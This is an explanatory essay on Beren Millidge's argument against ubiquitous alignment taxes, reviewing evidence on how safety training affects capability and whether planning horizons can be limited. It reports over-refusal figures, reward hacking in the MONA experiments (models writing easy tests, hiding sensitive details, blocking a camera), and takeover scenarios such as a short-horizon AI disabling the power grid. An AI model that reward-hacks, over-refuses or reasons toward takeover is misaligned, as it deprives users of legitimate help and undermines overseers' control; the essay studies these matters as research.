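# Beren Millidge's "Against ubiquitous alignment taxes": does making AI safe make it less useful?

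## What is an alignment tax, and what did Millidge argue about it?

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to build an AI system that is aligned rather than one that is not. "Aligned" means, roughly, that the system tries to do what the people who build and use it want. Some writers call this a safety tax. The word "tax" is a metaphor for a burden that careless developers can avoid.

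The size of an alignment tax affects whether anyone will use a safety method. Nobody has a reason to build an unsafe system if a safe one is as good and as cheap, but a developer whose safe system is much worse may lose customers to a rival who builds the unsafe one. In March 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published a short post, *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, which argues that people raise this worry too readily, and that they dismiss methods for limiting what an AI system can do without checking how large the tax would be or whether someone might accept it.

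### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, described the alignment tax before it had that name. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more) needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot always take the fastest route. He compared two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One takes every shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He claimed that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

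Yudkowsky supports this mostly with examples from other kinds of engineering. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs exceptional checking beforehand, and NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects at a hundred times the cost per line. These comparisons make it plausible that strict safety requirements add time, but they don't establish how much time AI would need. Yudkowsky offers the 50% figure as a sensible working assumption, not a measurement.

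The name came a little later. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the first recorded use to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano was thinking of a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and he described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Today the term covers both Yudkowsky's cost in time and Christiano's cost in capability (what a system can do). Millidge writes almost entirely about capability.

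Christiano's talk also included a map of the whole field, which he shared in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The map places the tax under the work of making AI aligned, which it separates from the work of making AI competent. It includes two responses to the tax. Society can pay it, for instance because companies and governments come to care enough to bear it or agree to bear it together. Or researchers can reduce it. They might take a type of algorithm that is already easy to align, perhaps because people can read how it reaches its decisions, and improve it until it competes with the best. They might also look for ways to align the algorithms that perform best.

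If there is no alignment tax, an aligned system does everything its unaligned counterpart does at the same cost, so a developer might as well align it. If the tax is total, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness, and the only choice is between an unaligned AI and none. Real alignment methods presumably fall between these extremes. The tax could also be negative, meaning that aligning a system makes it more useful.

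### Three kinds of tax, and a way to measure one of them

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability, measured by how much lower the aligned model scores on a task than the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having a version aligned enough to release.

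These can vary independently, as Leike's figures suggest. His "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions, cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on the size of the model. The delay from the alignment process had shrunk from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three later, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect the delay to stay this short, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need new methods in which AI helps with the evaluation.

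Researchers had usually measured the performance tax by comparing scores on standard tests before and after alignment training. Leike preferred to measure how much extra computing the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned model's performance, which converts more directly into money. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%.

Suppose the aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one. It then does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, the model needs to write four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks. He puts the tax at 40%, but by his own definition it is 0.1 × 3 = 30%, because the unaligned model would have written one of the four answers anyway. In general, if a share *f* of tasks needs the best of *n* answers, and tasks each take the same amount of work, the tax is *f* ×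 (*n* − 1).

The measure works well where a weaker model can make up for its weakness by trying again, but less well for outright refusals. If an aligned model declines a legitimate request every time, more attempts don't help, and the tax on that request is infinite however good the model is at everything else. An average over many tasks could hide this.

How much tax is too much depends on what the AI is for. In a market where customers can switch suppliers easily, Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He was far more relaxed about AI systems that do alignment research, since they do not have to win customers. Say that the alignment work for a new generation of models would cost 1% of what the models themselves cost to develop. A tax of 1,000% on that work would raise it to 11%, which is a lot of money but hardly a reason to give up. (This assumes that the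 tax does not also grow from one generation to the next.)

### The argument that Millidge attacks

Millidge's target is an argument about one family of safety methods, those that work mainly by keeping an AI system's capabilities within bounds. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A method that limits a system's capabilities makes the system perform worse than an unlimited one.
2. Developers will refuse any method with such a cost, or else the developers who accept it will lose to those who refuse.
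3. A method that nobody uses, or that only the losers use, does not make the AI systems that matter safe.
4. Therefore, methods that limit capabilities cannot work.

The third step is implicit in the post, but the argument needs it. Millidge says only that people often argue this way, without naming anyone, so it is hard to tell how many researchers hold such an absolute view. Leike's version is milder. He writes that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear *significant* taxes if nobody enforces alignment standards on all of them. Both qualifications leave room for limits on capability that the absolute version rules out.

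Step 2 also combines two different worries. One is that a developer who accepts the tax will lose to a competitor who does not. The other is that a developer may be reluctant to accept the tax even without competitors. Leike points out that such a developer would still earn less from a weaker product and lose revenue for every month of delay. A reply that deals only with competition therefore leaves the second worry unanswered.

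There are good reasons to accept step 1, at least as a general tendency. Testing a system before release uses staff and computing that could have gone into a stronger successor. Some testing helps developers improve the product, but safety may require much more than that. Requiring a person to approve each plan slows the system down and rules out plans that no person can understand. An AI without money, spare computers or open access to the internet can do less harm, but also less work. Even a reasonable rule, such as strict respect for laws and customs, will sometimes block an action that would have turned out well. Developers can adjust such precautions to make a system safer or more capable, and it is hard to imagine a serious safety plan without this tradeoff.

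But if every serious plan has a dial, having one isn't enough reason to reject a plan. The important question is how much capability the safe setting gives up. A method is close to hopeless if two things are true: an unsafe AI could do things that the safe one could never do, however much extra time, money or computing the safe one had, and the safe AI is too limited even to help researchers make more powerful systems safe. Otherwise, the tax is finite. A lower tax is better because more developers will accept it, but there is no particular level at which a method stops being worth discussing.

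Some developers will still trade safety for capability, even when the tax is modest, because they are ambitious or desperate for what a stronger system could do for them. Developers' selfish interest in keeping control of their own systems helps limit this. An agreement or law that bound all of them would help more, together with a way for outsiders to check how each developer had balanced safety and capability. The absolute argument depends on the assumption that all of these restraints will fail.

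### Millidge's four points

When he wrote the post, Millidge was Head of Research at Conjecture, a London company where he managed technical alignment research. Since July 2023 he has been a cofounder of Zyphra, which develops language models. He published the post on his personal blog and cross-posted it to LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI alignment takes place.

Millidge first argues that capability is not a single quantity. A limit can remove one ability and leave others intact, and sometimes customers want the limit. His example is the base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. It can produce a vast range of writing, most of it useless for practical work. Developers narrow that range by training the model further on examples of good answers (instruction fine-tuning) and towards answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback,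 or RLHF). The narrowed model produces a smaller range of text, but far more of it is useful. Millidge thinks buyers will often rationally give up some capability and generality for reliability.

Millidge's second point concerns abilities that nobody wants to buy. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone so that it can fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. Millidge sees this as an AI letting a huge, distant reward override everything else. A system that plans that far ahead is worth no more to present customers than one with a much shorter planning horizon (how far into the future it weighs the consequences of its actions). Shortening the horizon should therefore barely reduce the AI's usefulness.

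Millidge also disputed the claim that developers cannot tolerate even a small tax. That claim assumes an efficient market, where any firm with a slightly worse product quickly loses business. He expected the near-term market for AGI to be nothing like this. He predicted that a few rather conservative technology giants would dominate it, and that the race then starting between Google and the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI would settle into a "cosy and slow oligopoly". As evidence that competition was weak, he pointed to models that companies had built but not released. He thought OpenAI had almost certainly kept GPT-4 for many months before part of it appeared in the search engine Bing.

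Finally, governments can impose the alignment tax on everyone. Millidge notes that many industries already accept rules that slow them down and require safety procedures. In nuclear power, the rules can stop progress entirely, though he thinks there is much less reason for concern there than with AI. He wants people who work on AI policy to concentrate on regulation.

The four points address two different steps of the argument. Millidge's points about many-sided capabilities and abilities without buyers challenge step 1 by suggesting that the tax may be small, zero or negative. His points about markets and governments challenge step 2, and they make sense only if some tax remains, since nobody needs slack or a law to bear a tax of zero. The post therefore does not claim that alignment is free. Millidge objects that people apply the argument "too liberally", which is compatible with it being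 right in some cases.

The hardest cases are abilities that are both dangerous and valuable. If customers want an ability and limiting it would make AI safer, neither challenge to step 1 applies, and Millidge's argument depends entirely on the market and regulation. Millidge also says little about the extra development time that Yudkowsky began with. A limit that doesn't make AI less useful may still take years to design and test. That delay is also an alignment tax, but testing the finished product wouldn't reveal it.

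Millidge does not seem to have revised the argument since. None of the posts that *Beren's Blog* lists between March 2025 and April 2026 has alignment taxes as its stated topic. The closest is *Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment* (Millidge, 2025), which asks whether an AI should simply obey people or hold values of its own. In passing, he describes the personalities that earlier rounds of RLHF and similar training gave to AI models as "overly and annoyingly censorious and condescending", and suggests that growing commercial use of language models has helped push developers towards more obedient systems. This complicates his first point without retracting it, because RLHF was his leading example of a constraint that creates economic value, and here he says that it also produced behaviour that annoyed users.

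## Does training a model to behave well make it less capable?

Millidge's first point in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* depends on the difference between what a model can do at its best and what a user normally gets from it. Training that narrows a model's range of answers may make its best answers worse while improving its typical ones.

Suppose a base model answers a question usefully 5% of the time, and otherwise drifts off topic or follows the question with more questions. Suppose also that tuning raises the rate to 80%. The base model could match that rate if it tried many times and a perfect selector found a useful answer whenever there was one. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* answers is useful is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first passes 80% at 32 tries. By Leike's measure (the extra computing that an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one), the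 tuned model has a tax of about −97%, because it needs one answer where the base model needs 32.

More tries can also reverse the result. The tuned model might always succeed on 80% of the questions and always fail on the rest, because tuning removed the kinds of answer those questions need. Extra tries then don't help it, while the base model reaches 96% after 64 tries. That makes the base model more capable, but only for a user who has the selector to pick out the right answer. A computer can check a sum or test a program by running it, but somebody has to read all 64 drafts of a difficult letter.

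Something like this happens when developers train models to reason. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that training raised a model's success rate on a single try from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries fell as training went on. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before such training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when it had 64 tries at each, though only 23.5% of single tries worked, so training had mostly made an existing ability reliable.

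*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Its three trained models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), stayed clearly ahead of their untrained versions at every number of tries up to 16. But 16 tries is not many, since the base model in the example above has reached only 56% by then. All three experiments concern training for reasoning, not for safety, so they make the mechanism plausible but don't measure an alignment tax.

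### The early evidence from InstructGPT

The best-known measurement of an alignment tax comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to a range of requests. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. It used those predictions as the reward for training GPT-3 further.

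The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, so a careful user could get part of the gain without further training the model.

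Meanwhile, the largest model got worse at some standard tests. With examples in the prompt, its score on SQuADv2, which asks questions about a passage of text, fell from 69.8 to 52.0, and its score for translating French into English fell from 39.9 to 26.6. The researchers then mixed in more training on the ordinary text GPT-3 had first learned from. This brought the SQuADv2 score back to 69.9, but the translation score only to 36.8. On DROP, a reading test that requires counting and simple arithmetic, the score recovered more fully when the prompt included examples. With examples, it fell from 35.3 to 27.8 and recovered to 33.3. Without them, it fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2.

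So there was a tax, and a fairly simple change removed a good deal of it. It also fell largely on work that customers wanted less often, as Millidge's argument would predict. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests that customers sent to OpenAI, against about 18% for classification and question answering. The extra computing was modest too: the two main stages of tuning for the largest model took less than 2% of what GPT-3's original training had needed. (Leike's higher guess for the cost of InstructGPT also counts people and data.)

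Model size also seemed to matter. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that RLHF made Anthropic's smaller models worse on a wide variety of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on prompts without examples and did as well as before on prompts with them. One explanation is that the larger models had mainly become better at working out what they were being asked to do. Examples in the prompt supply the same information, which would explain why the advantage then disappears. Size can't be the only factor, though, since GPT-3 was even larger and training made it worse until OpenAI changed the method.

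### Is the tax negative?

Some people go further and conclude from results like these that the alignment tax can be negative. GPT-4 is both far more useful and far better behaved than its base model, and all the major developers use RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment. On this view, there is no tax if a safety technique improves a product so much that even a purely commercial company has to adopt it.

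This argument uses the wrong baseline, because a company that didn't care about safety would rarely sell a raw base model. It would sell a model trained only to be helpful. In RLHF, the people who rate answers usually reward both helpfulness and the avoidance of harm, but a developer could tell them to ignore harm. That seems unlikely to make the model less capable, and it would probably make it a little more useful, because it would refuse less. If so, the gain comes from the helpfulness training, and the safety training still makes the model somewhat less useful.

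Refusals probably make up only a small part of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. This doesn't answer the objection, though, because it implies that most of the gain has nothing to do with safety.

InstructGPT fits the objection well. Its training data prioritized helpfulness to the user, and Ouyang and colleagues show it complying with requests that might be harmful. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be polite, but much more when told to be as offensive as possible. The training had made the model easier to steer in either direction. Anthropic's researchers also found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in their own models. To measure how safety training affects capability, researchers have to train for safety separately from helpfulness.

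### What safety training costs on its own

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, did this with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model, s1.1-32B, had learned to reason from worked solutions. This had raised its average score on three maths and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but had also raised the share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%. The researchers then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short stock thought and a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the average test score fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before it learned to reason.

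That training took ten minutes on eight chips. In Leike's terms, the development tax was tiny and the performance tax was enormous.

A second set of 1,000 examples, called SafeChain, paired harmful questions with long chains of thought. Training on it lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. Training another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain lowered its score on a science test by eight points and slightly raised its rate of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

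These are crude forms of safety training. The short refusals in particular gave the model a thousand examples of thinking briefly and refusing, with no harmless questions among them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected a more specific cause. They thought that training on safety examples written by other models or people pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. They therefore had the model reword every example before training on it, and kept the original if the rewording was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it.

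They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, with three sets of safety examples. One contains short refusals from Huang's study. STAR-1 contains reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT has the model assess step by step whether a request is harmful.

| Study and model | Safety examples | Average accuracy, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
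| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4% → 32.5% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4% → 56.3% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 57.8% → 18.5% | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Short refusals, reworded | 57.8% → 48.7% | 55.1% → 1.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8% → 40.7% | 55.1% → 17.1% |
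| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | STAR-1, reworded | 57.8% → 44.1% | 55.1% → 4.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 57.8% → 21.1% | 55.1% → 40.0% |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | R1-ACT, reworded | 57.8% → 42.3% | 55.1% → 39.9% |

(The two studies average different ability tests, so the accuracy figures are comparable only within a study.)

Rewording the short refusals preserved 30 points of accuracy and barely reduced safety. With STAR-1 it preserved only three points, and in every case an alignment tax of at least nine points remained. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. That suggests the model could already tell which requests to refuse and needed little training to refuse them, in which case much of the accuracy lost in the heavier training was lost for very little gain in safety.

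Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to prevent the damage during training. Their models practise safety and reasoning together, through many small adjustments to their parameters. At each step, the researchers work out the direction of adjustment that would most improve safety, *s*, and the direction that would most improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product *s·r* is negative, they replace *s* with

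*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*.

This subtracts the part of *s* that works against reasoning. The remainder is at right angles to *r*, so a very small step in that direction improves safety without affecting reasoning. Real steps are larger, so a little damage to reasoning can still build up.

A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average score for maths, coding and knowledge barely fell, from 65.5 to 64.8. But one of its coding scores fell from 39.8 to 33.7, and it refused 48% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 5%. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22% but slightly weakened safety. Some of the alignment tax now took the form of over-refusal instead of weaker reasoning, which a user can't get around by asking again.

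### Losses that ability tests miss

Maths scores are weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary questions on sensitive subjects. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four safety-trained open models with counterparts that lacked the safety training. They asked the models harmless questions that sound risky, in English and five other languages, and counted how often another AI model judged the counterpart's answer more helpful.

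In most cases this happened more often outside English, so safety training reduced the models' usefulness more for people using other languages. Many of these people also got less protection than English users. One of the models, Qwen3, lost little usefulness in some languages because its safety training had hardly any effect there.

Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of questions but little of the loss on the other two sets. There, the safety-trained models did answer, but they tended to give fewer practical steps and cover less of the subject, which a developer who only counts refusals would not notice.

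### Teaching good behaviour earlier

Huang, Xie and Sun all added safety to a finished model, while Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added it when the model was still learning to predict text. They trained several base models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model's training text included millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. One question was whether to build a successor that shares its developers' goals or one that secretly keeps its own.

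The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On topics that the documents didn't cover, the figures were 40% and 6%. The model with the added documents was still less likely to choose the misaligned action after the researchers trained both models as assistants.

After that further training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven ability tests, while the models with added documents averaged between 45% and 47%. A four-point drop is about 8% of the ordinary model's score, and the score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. A cheaper version, which added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, lost two points on average and kept most of the benefit. The researchers could not afford to repeat the runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to chance.

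This is much better than Huang's result, but the two studies measure different things, and a model could pass either test and fail the other. Huang's team wanted a model that refuses dangerous requests from users, while Tice's team wanted one that doesn't itself choose to deceive people or seek power. Tice's team tested this with two-option questions, which are very different from real tasks.

It is also uncertain how far these figures apply to the leading commercial models. Tests on small open models can show that a particular training recipe causes a tax and that a better one avoids most of it, which is good evidence that safety never required the larger loss. But they cannot show how large the tax is for a developer who mixes safety examples into a far bigger training programme and checks for lost abilities along the way.

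The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who also applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This loss of about one point is encouraging because the model is nearly a hundred times the size of the 7-billion-parameter models. But DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025 and is far behind today's best models, and MMLU measures little of the long reasoning that suffered most in Huang's study. A direct answer would require comparing a leading model with an otherwise identical model that had no safety training. Normally, only the developer could do that.

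### Do safety tests measure safety?

Anyone who claims that a model became both safer and more capable needs a safety test that isn't really a capability test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how well common safety tests meet this condition. They combined the results of twelve ability tests into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

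For comparison, the average correlation between ability tests was 67.5%. Several safety tests had higher correlations: ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge (82.2%); TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions (81.2%); and MT-Bench, which scores conversations in a way meant to match human preferences (78.7%). Scores on around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress in safety.

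This weakens the InstructGPT result as evidence for a negative tax. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but preference ratings tend to rise with capability, and they don't show that the model was safer. The correlations don't discredit every joint gain, however, because they come from comparing different models, whereas InstructGPT and GPT-3 share the same base model. When only the alignment training changes, a better TruthfulQA score cannot come from a bigger model, though it might still come from a better grasp of the question.

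On other tests, more capable models scored as less safe. They were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer a user seemed to want (a correlation of −66.8%), and they were somewhat easier to trick into harmful answers. The most negative correlations, between −81% and −88%, were for tests of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model scores as safer on these tests by getting more questions wrong, so any improvement is by definition a loss of capability. The important question is whether the model loses other capabilities too.

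## Can dangerous capabilities be limited at little cost?

Millidge uses long-range planning as his example of a dangerous ability that developers could limit without losing anything customers want. In his paperclip scenario, the AI kills everyone so that the universe will be full of paperclips billions of years from now.

Millidge compares the paperclip AI's reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but someone who multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability will still hand over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough. The comparison isn't exact, because a very capable AI might have a good chance of success. But both decisions depend on the reward being huge, so a limit that makes distant rewards count for less should change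 them.

### What a discount would cost

A discount factor can shorten a planning horizon by reducing the value of a reward by a fixed proportion for each day of delay. With a daily factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives after *t* days is worth 0.99ᵗ of its full value now. The table compares this factor with one much closer to 1.

| Delay | Value left at 0.99 a day | Value left at 0.9999 a day |
|---|---|---|
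| 90 days | 40% | 99% |
| 1 year | 2.6% | 96% |
| 10 years | effectively none | 69% |
| 50 years | effectively none | 16% |
| 1 billion years | effectively none | effectively none |

Suppose the AI could turn every one of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe into a paperclip. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, all those paperclips would be worth less to it than a single paperclip today if they were more than about 50 years away.

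The same factor would make the AI useless for a lot of ordinary work. The AI would choose a project that yields its reward after a year only if that reward were about 39 times as large as one available today, and very few projects offer that much.

The gentler factor avoids most of this loss, since a one-year project keeps 96% of its value. It still makes the universe of paperclips worth less than one paperclip if the prize is more than about 5,000 years away. Millidge is therefore right that ruling out billion-year plans barely reduces the AI's usefulness to customers. But a 50-year plan keeps 16% of its value, so the AI would still prefer it to honest work today if its reward were more than about six times as large. Seizing control of a large economy might well bring that much. How much a limit reduces usefulness depends on how quickly the most dangerous plans could succeed, which nobody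 knows.

### Would a short horizon make an AI safe?

One commenter on Millidge's LessWrong post welcomed the idea of an AGI that plans only three months ahead, but doubted that anyone would work out how to build one in time. The commenter asked what progress researchers had made towards it in about 19 years of work on alignment. Another commenter pointed to existing proposals, including steeply discounting future rewards and Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's idea of using many specialised systems in place of one general agent.

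Choosing a discount factor is easy, but it's harder to make sure a trained system adopts it. Developers use the factor to score behaviour during training. The system may learn a goal that earns high scores in training but extends much further into the future once the system is in use.

The form of the discount also matters. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that a competent AGI would probably remove a hyperbolic discount, under which value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Such a discount makes preferences change as a date approaches, so the system has a reason to stop its later self from changing course. A fixed daily factor avoids this because the relative value of outcomes on two dates stays the same as the dates approach.

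If developers could impose a short horizon, it would offer some protection even when they got the goal slightly wrong. Suppose they want a language model to predict well, but it learns the goal of lowering the number in the computer's memory that records its prediction error. If that goal covers only the current round of training, the model might tamper with the number when it had the chance, but it would have no reason to manipulate people into changing the number months later.

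But one reply to Millidge argued that an AI with a three-month horizon would still see people as a threat, since they might build a rival superintelligence before it completed its plan. The reply suggested that killing everyone might be too much trouble, so the AI might instead destroy the electricity supply and cause enough chaos to prevent repairs.

The discount factor of 0.99 has the same weakness. A reward 90 days away keeps 40% of its value, so a takeover that needed 90 days would be worth attempting if its reward were about two and a half times that of honest work available now. A short horizon removes the motive for only some catastrophes, so other safeguards would have to deal with the rest.

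### Do customers want longer plans?

A third commenter thought that Millidge's point was good but that developers might end up "picking up pennies in front of the steamroller". The commenter argued that better planning and long-term coherence are valuable on timescales from minutes to years, so each extension of an AI's planning horizon would bring in some money, even if going too far would eventually make the AI less valuable.

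The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then estimated the task length, in human working time, at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. It was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure was very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

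In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

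The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The true value behind a 40-hour estimate could then be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

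Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The gains of 2026 are all in the range above 30 minutes.

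Results may differ for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure still grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

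All this supports the commenter's claim that developers will keep extending what their systems can do, but it is much weaker evidence about planning horizons, because METR measures how long a person needs for a task. An AI might finish a week of human work in a few hours and give no weight to anything that happens afterwards. An AI could also buy a 30-year bond in a second, and that decision might depend on consequences decades away.

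Because of this difference, a short horizon limits an AI's usefulness less than the earlier figures suggest. An AI working around the clock at ten times human speed could finish a year of human work, about 2,000 hours, in just over eight days. At a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the reward for finishing would keep 92% of its value. The factor of 39 applies only when the result itself takes a year to arrive, as it might with a clinical trial or a new business. But speed also lets the AI do more harm before its horizon ends.

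Customers who want an AI to run a business will presumably want it to consider the next several years. The commenter's objection is therefore strong against a time horizon of weeks or months, but weak against one of centuries.

### Training for the short term

An AI with a short horizon can still do useful long-term work if somebody else looks ahead for it. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

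Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action at step *t* that leads to the largest total

*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ* is the discount factor. An early action therefore gets credit for rewards that it makes possible later, including rewards from cheating. MONA drops all the later terms and trains the system to maximise

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

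where *A*ₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The system can take a first step in a long plan, but only because the overseer thinks it is a good step. It gets no extra credit if the step later turns out to help it cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then the program itself, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, a model summarised loan applications before deciding on them, and ordinary training taught it to hide a sensitive personal detail in the summary and use it in the decision. In the third, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward.

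MONA largely prevented these strategies without requiring the overseer to detect them. The MONA systems received less of the flawed reward but did more of what the designers wanted, so the limit made them more useful in these settings.

That result may not carry over to harder work. Ordinary training can discover a good plan that no overseer would have foreseen, and MONA gives that up. Its performance tax grows as promising steps become harder for people to recognise. Good approval also takes time and expertise, which adds a development tax. Experiments with two-step tasks and a small simulated grid can't show how large either tax would be for an AI that does a week's work at a time. MONA also removes only the incentive to learn a multi-step trick, so a model that had already learned one elsewhere might keep using it.

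### Tools and agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave an older reason to doubt that such limits would last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) considers the proposal to build AI as a tool that only answers questions or makes predictions, leaving every action to a person. Gwern argued that agents, which act for themselves, would outperform such tools in two ways. An agent is faster because it doesn't have to wait for a person to read its advice and decide. It can also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power.

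Gwern's first argument applies to MONA if people have to approve steps while the system works, but less so if they approve them only during training. The second argument applies to any method that stops a system from finding its own way to learn. Commercial AI has moved towards agents, and METR's long tasks would make little sense for a system that only answered questions.

But an agent can act independently without planning far ahead. A program that trades shares in milliseconds is an agent, and it may not plan past the end of the day. Gwern's argument is a strong objection to keeping a person in every decision, but a much weaker one to Millidge's proposal. Some customers also want tight limits on agents. Another commenter under Millidge's post pointed out that self-driving cars and robots have almost no economic value if they are so unreliable that they do more harm than good.

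### A tax that changes as AI improves

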